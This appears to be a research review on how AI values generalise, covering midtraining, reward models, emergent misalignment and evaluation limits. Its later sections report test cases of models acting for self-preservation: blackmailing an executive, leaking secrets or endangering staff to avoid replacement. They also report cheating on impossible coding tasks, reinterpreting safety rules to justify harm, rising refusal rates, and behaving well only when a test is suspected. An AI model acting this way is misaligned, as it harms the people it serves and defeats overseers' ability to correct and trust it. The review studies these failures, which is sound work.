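All these approaches rely at some stage on people judging well, whether as the starting point for a simulation or as parties to a negotiation. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, doubts that they always can. Machine learning systems often fail on unusual inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be immune. Even a well-meaning AI could put people in situations so new that their moral development couldn't keep up.

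If this is right, asking Ana is less safe than it seems. An assistant that tried thousands of products, arguments and experiences to find what she liked best might end up exploiting a weakness in her judgement, as a system can exploit errors in a reward model. Her enthusiastic approval would be poor evidence that the assistant had helped her.

One remedy is to let people reflect in familiar, supportive conditions, with time, company and no pressure from anyone who gains from their answer. But more reflection may not make people safer. Someone with an elaborate theory might reason his way to killing a whole class of people, when a simple feeling of horror would have stopped him. A careful process would treat such feelings as warnings, though Ana's squeamishness shows they can also be misleading.

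Armstrong is more optimistic that people can extend their values without disaster, at least when they have to carry out their plans. History gives some support for this, but people usually met new technologies gradually and had time to notice mistakes, so it is weaker evidence about a period in which AI produces unfamiliar options much faster.

Machines that reflect on people's behalf may have similar weaknesses. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained language models on moral arguments that the models themselves had scored, which made them more decisive but also pliable. The researchers tested consistency by reversing the order of the options in 1,267 moral scenarios. They tested whether the models would resist a user's assumptions by checking how often they sided with the writers of 1,391 posts asking for everyday advice. A model can therefore give Ana the same verdict whichever option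 comes first and still change it to please her.

### Predicting moral change

If people will eventually form a view about the bears, a system could try to predict it from how moral views have changed before. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built tests for this kind of prediction. They worried that AI trained on present-day preferences would reinforce present-day moral mistakes.

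The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, and trained a small and a large language model on the text of each of nine centuries. They used these 18 models to represent the people of each period, and summarised each model's values in 19 numbers, using 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews.

In one task, an AI learned from the preferences of each century in turn and scored higher the closer its values were to those of later centuries. In another, the researchers also trained the human stand-ins on the AI's answers, so the AI could influence the values it was learning. They then compared the stand-ins' values with those of later centuries.

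The simplest strategy was to follow each century's preferences as they arrived. Another was to project them two centuries ahead. Each preference between two answers was scored −1 or +1. If the score rose from −1 to +1 in a century, the projection added 2 for each of the next two centuries, giving +3 and then +5, and the AI was trained on the +5. A score that stayed at +1 was projected to remain there, so a preference that had just reversed got five times as much weight as one that hadn't changed.

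The researchers used both strategies with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and with direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Where they ran two versions of a strategy, the table gives the better score.

| Task and training | Following | Projecting two centuries ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting later values, reinforcement learning | 23.25 | 29.49 |
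| Predicting later values, direct preference optimisation | 31.68 | 30.07 |
| Learning from people while influencing them, direct preference optimisation | 36.65 | 38.96 |

Projection helped in two of these three comparisons. In the task with mutual influence, projection combined with reinforcement learning damaged the AI's ability to follow instructions so badly that it got no score. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Their stand-ins reflected historical trends in values poorly, and 99.94 per cent of the documents were in English. The stand-ins were also adapted from Llama 3, which had already learned from a great deal of modern text.

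Qiu and colleagues' scoring treats later values as better ones. They wanted to avoid assuming a direction for moral progress, but this means an AI that correctly anticipated a crueller century would score well. Arbital gives two reasons not to simply ask an AI what people will think in a thousand years. The AI's own actions will affect the answer, and even without its influence, people might accidentally damage their judgement before then, for example while trying to modify their brains.

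Suppose a system correctly predicts that almost everyone will approve of the bears in fifty years. That could be because people will have learned that the bears enjoy their lives, or because the bears, which are very good listeners, will have persuaded their owners. Arbital suggests counting only changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. To apply this rule, the system would also have to predict why people will change their minds.

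## What language models carry over to new situations

Ana's assistant would probably run on a language model, and researchers can measure how such models interpret people's choices. For example, they can show a model choices that two explanations fit equally well, then give it a case where the explanations predict different choices.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if the wait is longer. By coincidence, all these doctors specialise in family medicine. An assistant that understands the patient will recommend any doctor who explains the options well, whereas one that has learned the coincidental pattern will recommend only family doctors, even if they don't explain the options.

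### Separating a value from a surface feature

The benchmark turns this example into a large experiment with eleven values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values. It also uses twenty pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address, that crowdworkers had rated as shallow preferences.

In each test, a fictional user repeatedly chooses between two AI agents. The user always picks the agent with one value and one surface feature, such as honesty and formal language, over the agent with a second value and the opposite feature, such as fairness and informal language. The model must then predict whether the user would choose an honest, informal agent or a fair, formal one.

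The researchers made 400 combinations of values and features, set in eight areas such as healthcare and finance. They wrote ten test questions for each combination and asked each question three times, after 5, 20 and 40 examples (the paper's results give the smallest number as 4). Each of the nine models therefore answered 12,000 questions. On average, the models chose the agent with the user's value 30 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

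The table shows how often each model chose that agent, first with a plain question and then with two changes to the prompt that the researchers tried on a smaller sample of questions.

| Model | Plain question | Asked to reason first | Told to follow the user's values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
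| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, though not in every family. The larger Llama scored 13 points below the smaller one, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6 points above Flash-Lite. More examples made almost no difference. The models followed the user's value 31 per cent of the time with the fewest examples and 30 per cent with 20 or 40. Which value the user held mattered more. The models followed respect for tradition 51 per cent of the time and did worst with honesty and self-improvement.

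Asking the models to reason first lowered the average to 25 per cent. They often mentioned the surface features in their written reasons, which the prompt limited to 50 words. Telling them to rely on the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences raised the average only to 33 per cent.

### What the 30 per cent measures

Both predictions fit the examples. Suppose a model starts with a 40 per cent probability that the user cares about honesty and a 60 per cent probability that the user cares about formal language. Both explanations predict every example equally well, so these probabilities stay the same however many examples the model sees. This would explain why extra examples didn't help. If the model always gives the answer it considers more likely, it will choose the formal agent every time and score zero, even though it gave honesty a 40 per cent chance. The 30 per cent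 is therefore a poor guide to how much weight the models gave to values. The user may also care about both honesty and formal language, and the examples don't show how much each matters, just as Ana's commute didn't show how she weighed scenery against fares.

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and sometimes the surface feature is at least as good a guess. In one sample test, the user has chosen legal assistants that avoid causing harm and send frequent updates over ones that correct past errors and send few. Avoiding harm and correcting errors both sound like careful work, so a human reader might well conclude that this user likes updates. The researchers didn't give people the same task, so the results don't show whether people would do better than the models.

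The result is harder to dismiss when the prompt explicitly tells models to follow the user's values, because only one answer is then right. The models still chose it only a third of the time. In a separate check, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which value a user preferred and asked which of two agents that user would choose. The models picked the matching agent 95.3 per cent of the time, and people did so 91 per cent of the time. They conclude that models have trouble inferring which value lies behind a set of choices. This is plausible, but the check gave the models no evidence about the user's taste in surface features, so in the main test they may have recognised the value and still given the feature too much weight.

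The models made each of these predictions from examples in a single prompt, without being trained on them. The benchmark therefore measures their default inferences about people when the evidence is ambiguous. Training on similar data could have a different effect.

The models are also old, the newest dating from April 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat on later models, which often reason at length before they answer. A current model might do much better with the explicit instruction. Without it, a more capable model might not score higher, because the examples would still fit both explanations. If all of Ana's doctors had been in family medicine, a capable assistant would do better to ask whether that mattered to her than to guess.

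Information about a person's other values can help a model predict their views on a new subject. *ExpertIVS* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash received a person's demographic details and a profile covering 12 kinds of value, then predicted the person's questionnaire answers about a thirteenth. It was right 57.4 per cent of the time, 5.3 per cent better than the baseline. It did better on subjects where most people agree, such as ethical values, than on divisive ones such as economic values. Some of its success may therefore come from predicting the most common answer rather than from using the connections between one person's values.

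### Training on one value and measuring the others

Liu and colleagues trained their models and measured how far the effects spread. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. These include preferring reversible actions to irreversible ones and answering requests without moralising.

They trained four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. In one method, a model learned from 4,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer clearly fitted the value better. In the other, it learned to imitate 5,000 synthetic answers that followed the value. Existing datasets had enough comparisons for only 49 of the values, so the main results cover training on those 49 and testing on 66.

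The tests consisted of 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. Another language model scored how well each response followed a value, and the average over all the scenarios involving that value gave a number between 0 and 1. Let a be the score for value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ the score afterwards. The effect of the training is:

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a), if the score rises or stays the same

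G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a, if the score falls

Suppose a model scores 0.60 for preferring reversible actions. If training it to avoid white lies raises that score to 0.70, the training has closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, and G is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If the score instead falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, and G is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25. Losses are divided by the original score because dividing them by the remaining gap would exaggerate losses from high scores. A fall from 0.95 to 0.65, for example, would give a G of −6 instead of about −0.32.

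The G scores for every pair form a table of 49 rows and 66 columns. Training on a value closed 26 to 42 per cent of the gap for that value, depending on the model and the method. The side effects on other values were smaller but still considerable. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on comparisons, G averaged 0.33 for the intended value. For the other values, the magnitude of G averaged 0.18, and in the worst case a value lost 79 per cent of its score.

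Some losses were unavoidable, because each test scenario forces a choice between two values and a response that does better by one usually does worse by the other. The pattern of gains and losses was still similar across the experiments, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. It depended more on the training method than on the model. The patterns of two models trained the same way correlated at 0.87 or above, while the correlation between the two methods was never higher than 0.69.

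### What to check in a list of values

Companies that write lists of values for their models would like to know about these side effects before training. Looking for similar entries in the list would help them little, because the similarity between descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the spread.

Similarity between a model's internal representations of two values was a much better guide, but its correlation with the rankings was 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of their variation. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on one value may affect a second more than the reverse.

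Someone writing a list of values should therefore not assume that an entry will affect only the behaviour it describes, or mainly the entries that sound like it. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be warmer and more empathetic also made them more sycophantic and less accurate. Comparing the definitions of warmth and accuracy would not reveal that risk. Adding examples of what each value means in practice seems to help predict such effects, since the researchers' predictions improved substantially when they compared the text of sample responses instead of descriptions. Writers could also train a small model on one entry at a time, preferably with the method they plan to use on the final model, and measure what else changes.

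*DVMap* (2026) trained models to predict people's answers to survey questions about values from their demographic details. The models generally improved more on new questions that were close in meaning to the training questions. However, when two questions sounded alike but people answered them for different reasons, training on one could worsen predictions about the other.

Liu and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on 64 lists of six values each and tested how firmly each resulting model kept to its list. They inserted a reply that violated the list into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. Models were more likely to return to their values if the six values had similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. For similarity between the values' descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.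 A list of similar values may still be a poor choice, since six versions of politeness might hold up well in this test but leave out most of what people want from an assistant.

A model's values can also change with the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models rank countries and choose between outcomes while working in different contexts, and the models' expressed preferences shifted substantially. A company that tests a model's values only in ordinary conversations could miss differences in how it behaves when handling legal documents or customer complaints.

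### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

The same problem arises earlier in reward models, whose scores developers use to train other models. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could adjust to what different users ask for. They collected 1,097 sets of four answers to the same question, each in a different style. For each answer, they wrote a version of the question that called for its style. In a set about armed robbery, a short, formal answer suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one suits a talk for teenagers.

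The best reward model scored the right answer higher than a single alternative 69.97 per cent of the time. The best accuracy for ranking the right answer above all three alternatives was only 49.27 per cent, where guessing would give 25. The second figure matters more for a system that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Language models wrote both the questions and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the sets, so some of the answers labelled as right may be debatable.

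In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models on cases where the models disagreed. They rewrote 1,000 prompts to be harder and less familiar, and collected answers from a range of language models. For each pair of reward models, they selected the ten cases with the largest disagreement, 450 in all, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which answer was better. The top reward model agreed with the judge 91.6 per cent of the time, and the bottom one 24.9 per cent.

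The test can only rank the models against one another, so the low score does not mean that the bottom model would be wrong about three quarters of new inputs. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so the scores of all ten must average about 50 per cent, as they do. A different judge might rank the models differently.

Four of the reward models took part in both studies, and the results conflict.

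| Reward model | Preferred the answer in the requested style | Agreed with the judge on disputed answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.99% | 24.9% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.66% | 44.1% |

The two reward models that were best at recognising the requested style came last on the disputed answers. A reward model can therefore perform well on one kind of unfamiliar input and badly on another, and a single score for generalisation would not show this difference.

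Unlike those two studies, *DualEval* (2026) used people's own choices as the standard, with answers to real users' prompts. A public reward model correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred in 70.8 per cent of pairs in mathematics but only 57.3 per cent in coding. The coding figure comes from 195 pairs and has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the model may have done little better than chance. A proprietary reward model was right 87.5 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73.9 per cent in coding. The prompts weren't chosen to be unusual, and the public model's errors in coding may be due to something other than unfamiliar data.

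Scores on familiar data can overstate or understate how well a model transfers. In the tests by Le and colleagues, some students beat their teachers on familiar comparisons and fell behind on new ones. With one training method, however, the student was 15.67 points less accurate than its teacher on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, but 9.95 and 6.25 points more accurate on two other datasets. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have rejected that student even though it transferred well.

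### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in language models they had trained to write insecure code. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists other training data that can produce it, including harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic tastes and examples of exploiting flaws in a reward. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) found the same effect in reward models. They started with one that preferred sound advice to harmful advice in all 799 test pairs, and trained it on 1,000 comparisons that labelled harmful medical advice as the better answer. It then preferred the harmful answer in 86.0 per cent of pairs from seven other fields,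 such as law and home safety. When the training used financial advice instead, the figure was 97.3 per cent. When they trained the original model to prefer politer medical advice, with no harmful answers in the data, it preferred the harmful answer in only 9.5 per cent of the test pairs, so the harmful content caused most of the change. The effect was weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the two models trained on harmful advice preferred the harmful answer in 16.9 and 36.9 per cent of pairs. Both lost only about 5 points on a standard benchmark for reward models and still beat another well-regarded model, so a developer who downloaded one and checked its overall score would probably not notice the problem.

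## Training that changes how values generalise

Puri and Prakash found that the effects of narrow training can spread widely. A model always generalises from its training examples in some way, so developers try to choose how, for instance by changing what the model reads before it sees the examples or which behaviour they reward.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. They then train it on example conversations (fine-tuning) or with rewards. Some add a stage called midtraining before fine-tuning, where the model trains on a smaller set of chosen documents.

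### Default values from pretraining

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a situation is unlike anything in a model's safety training, the model falls back on what its pretraining text led it to expect of an AI, and that much of this comes from science fiction. The paper studied a test in which a model working as a company's email agent learns from the emails that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed him.

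At the time, most of Claude's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so the model had little guidance for a case like this. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. That makes sense if safety training had shaped a character called Claude and the model treated the scenario as a story about a different AI.

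*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of pretraining more directly. It compared models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. Each of 4,174 questions offered a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the designing AI's own goals. For about two thirds of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text for the models that received them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

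| Pretraining text about AI | Questions with similar documents | Other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unchanged text. But the models didn't simply imitate the documents. Those about badly behaved AIs had no effect on the other questions, and after fine-tuning, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on unchanged text. One possible explanation is that a model has to recognise bad behaviour before fine-tuning can teach it to avoid it.

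The models were small and answered questions with two options, and even the questions without matching documents had the same format as the rest. The results are good evidence that pretraining sets defaults, but weaker evidence about what a capable model would do with access to someone's email.

### Documents that explain the examples

Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model might learn to prefer affordable things, American things, or just certain cheeses. The ambiguity is the same as in Ana's commute, where the slow train was both scenic and cheap.

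Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to resolve it by training models on documents about a Model Spec, which is a developer's description of how its models should behave. They wrote two specs, one justifying the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They generated documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of a small Llama model on each set. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

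The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on cheese showed weaker effects.

If a model had read that Ana takes the slow train for the view, it would predict that she would choose the scenic train on holiday, but if it had read that she takes it to save money, it would predict the cheap one.

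Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models and asked whether the documents really changed what the models learned from the cheese data. The documents might instead have taught the preference for cheap things by themselves. To separate the two, they calculated:

Interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

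T is how strongly a model shows the trait, measured here by how often it prefers the cheaper item. Suppose a model with neither kind of training prefers it 40 per cent of the time. Training on the cheese data alone raises this to 45, the documents alone raise it to 60, and both together raise it to 65. The interaction is 65 − 45 − 60 + 40 = 0. The documents add 20 points with or without the cheese data, so they didn't change how the model extended the cheese data. If both together gave 80, the interaction would be 15.

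Each of the six models had two interactions, one for affordability and one for America. Six of the 12 interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were not statistically significant. Llama had the largest effect for America (16 points) and none for affordability, while Mistral's Nemo had the largest for affordability (20 points) and none for America. So training on documents can steer how values generalise, but at this scale developers can't rely on it.

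### From conversations to actions

Li and colleagues also applied the method to serious misconduct. Their spec explained why an AI should not protect itself at other people's expense, partly by discussing how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and by drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained models first on documents about this spec, then on short conversations in which an assistant followed it. They then tested the models as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can respond by leaking company secrets or putting an employee in danger.

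| Training | Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved | Qwen3-32B misbehaved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither documents nor conversations about the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and conversations | 5% | 7% |

The conversations contained no tools or long chains of events, so the models had extended what they learned to a very different setting. Baines and colleagues confirmed the main result with the released models and with their own training runs, so it is much better supported than the result about cheese.

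Adding the documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. On Qwen3, the combined method matched training on conversations alone while using a tenth as many conversations when they included written reasoning, and a sixtieth as many when they didn't. With enough conversations that included reasoning, though, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether the documents still added anything.

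### Rules or reasons

Developers disagree about how to write such a document. Explicit rules are easier to check but can't cover every case. A model that understands why a rule exists may work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention, although a general reason may leave it too much freedom. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, and the second also explained the reasons for each. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training data for all three.

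Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced misconduct. The difference between the two was clearest in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5's rate of policy misuse was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations. For Qwen3, the corresponding rates were 6, 2 and 0 per cent.

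An explanation might help because it shows what a rule is for. Suppose Ana tells her assistant never to share her address. A florist needs it to deliver flowers she has ordered, and an old acquaintance asks for it without saying why. If the assistant knows she worries about a former partner finding her, it can probably handle both requests sensibly. With only the rule, it might refuse the florist or treat the acquaintance as an exception. Still, an experiment with five rules and one type of misconduct doesn't settle how to write a whole spec, and the subrules also helped.

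Kutasov and colleagues found a similar contrast in example conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training the model on thousands of generated scenarios similar to the tests, with the assistant behaving well in every one, lowered the rate only to 15 per cent.

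The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions telling the assistant, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI in the world and to respect human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often in the new set. Training on the best version lowered misconduct to about 3 per cent.

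The most efficient training data looked much less like the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant has nothing to gain or lose.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of these | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
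| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

From advising other people, the model had apparently learned how to act when its own position was at stake. However, this depended on the quality of the answers it was trained on. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. When the researchers left this step out, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training.

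Kutasov and colleagues plausibly conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their better answers also differed in other ways. The extra instructions asked for openness, honesty and deference to people, and the rewriting improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice the same and vary only whether the assistant explained it.

### Why training close to the test did not fix the wider problem

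Anthropic also has an automated assessment that puts models in a broad range of situations, most of them unlike the blackmail test. Training on scenarios close to the blackmail test greatly improved results on that test but did not reduce misconduct in the automated assessment. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best on the assessment's overall measure.

The generated scenarios all had much the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical shortcut to it appears. A model can do well on all of them by learning to recognise this structure and decline the shortcut. The data doesn't require it to learn anything about honesty or the limits of its authority that would also apply when, say, a user wants help misleading a customer. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun could get the coin in every training level by running to the right.

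Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on the generated scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

Training on data similar to a test also makes the test less useful. A model trained on scenarios like those in a blackmail test may learn to pass it without becoming much safer, and the developer can no longer rely on the test to reveal unsafe behaviour.

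Varied training seems to help values generalise. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, few of which involved anything like blackmail. With a large enough set, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour did not erase the benefit of the documents. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats and varied the background instructions. The tools were useless for the tasks, but the model still improved slightly faster on the misconduct tests.

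### Rewarding good traits

Emergent misalignment raises the question of whether good behaviour can also spread from a narrow area. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 fields. In one conversation, a user is about to publish a post about turmeric and Crohn's disease and can't find a study that the assistant cited earlier. The model earns reward for plainly retracting the claim and offering only what the user can check.

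These conversations made up 5 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning, and the rest was standard material. A comparison model received only standard material, with the same amount of computing. The model trained on the conversations did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 other evaluations of honesty, safety, cheating on tasks and helpfulness in health care. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

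In a stricter version, the 5 per cent consisted entirely of conversations about health. That model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations, with 14 significant gains and one significant decline. One evaluation used impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added data was about programming. In the other direction, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on the health evaluations.

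Jagadeesh and colleagues then checked several other explanations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven did when they rewarded the traits. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the change. The trait-trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chats. But refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

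It is harder to say how far the behaviour generalised. Health advice and programming look very different, but both can lead a model to claim success falsely. A model that learned not to bluff about medical studies may therefore have needed little generalisation to stop faking test results. Jagadeesh and colleagues include such shared tendencies in their hypothesis. They looked for them in the scores of many OpenAI models and found that results on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.107. This is more than chance would produce, but far too little to suggest that alignment is a single quality.

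Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's claim that current language models can't generalise values. It also suggests that rewarding a few broad traits could be more practical than targeting a long list of behaviours separately, if doing so can improve many of them at once.

### Where the transfer fades

Other experiments had less success. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the documents that Tice and colleagues had created, using a larger model about the size of o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

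On two-option questions like those in the original study, the copies scored in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the copy trained on documents about good AIs and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning generally affected the results more than the documents did.

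OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. That would explain why reading about bad AIs sometimes helped. It would also mean the model learned little from what the AI in each story chose to do.

These results contradict Anthropic's less directly than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about the constitution, then reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI used short fictional scenarios, then training that rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The effect of such material may last when later training supports it and fade when later training is about something else.

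Baines and colleagues studied what happens when later training slightly contradicts the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly among qualified crews, and the other described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a large model, on each set for 190 million tokens. They then trained both copies on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest.

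When the researchers tested the copies on voyages where the two principles disagreed, the copies usually chose as their documents had described. The charter copy followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit copy took the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the training after changing 164 of the examples (2 per cent) to favour the opposite principle. These rates fell to 13 per cent for the charter copy and 46 per cent for the profit copy.

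In conversation, the charter copy still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change. Huang and colleagues measured a similar gap between stated values and choices, but here the researchers know which examples caused it.

The documents gave more protection in the misconduct experiment. After training on the documents and conversations, with no conflicting examples, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 6 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of the conversations went against the spec, this rose to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model that wasn't trained on the documents. When 20 per cent of the conversations went against the spec, the misconduct rate was 67 per cent, about the same as before training.

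In evidence from real people, far more than 2 per cent of the examples would conflict with the documents. If the documents explained that Ana values her sleep, most of her recorded evenings would suggest otherwise, because she let another episode play. A developer would first have to remove or reinterpret those evenings, which again requires an assumption about which choices express her values.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the models had read about but never seen demonstrated in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter and 19 per cent if it hadn't. For a smaller Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of these two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.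 In a second setting, the models read about an invented version of Python. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air used four of the invented language's unusual rules 74.6 per cent of the time when they applied. After fine-tuning on examples of four different rules, this fell to 49.6 per cent.

This is a serious problem for value generalisation, because the point of a written principle is to cover cases that nobody can demonstrate. But the settings were artificial, and most of the results come from a single training run. An arbitrary clause about registry ranks may also be harder to extend than honesty, which comes up very often in pretraining data. Baines and colleagues copied public methods, and they expect that the leading companies have better ones.

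### What the tests can miss

Several of these methods reduced misconduct to nearly zero, which makes it hard to compare them or to know how much risk remains. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, its true rate of misconduct could still be about 1 per cent. That estimate applies only to situations like those in the trials. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of zero on their misconduct tests does not guarantee good behaviour in other scenarios.

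A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models often suspect this. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of test scenarios and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in 30 per cent of the remaining scenarios, it will misbehave in 3 per cent of test scenarios overall. In real use, where it might suspect a test only 10 per cent of the time, the same model would misbehave in 27 per cent of comparable situations.

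Training could lower the measured rate by making the model more likely to suspect a test, without changing what it does when it thinks the situation is real. OpenAI's midtraining study did not control for this. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models can't have read about the scenario in pretraining, but they could still have found it contrived.

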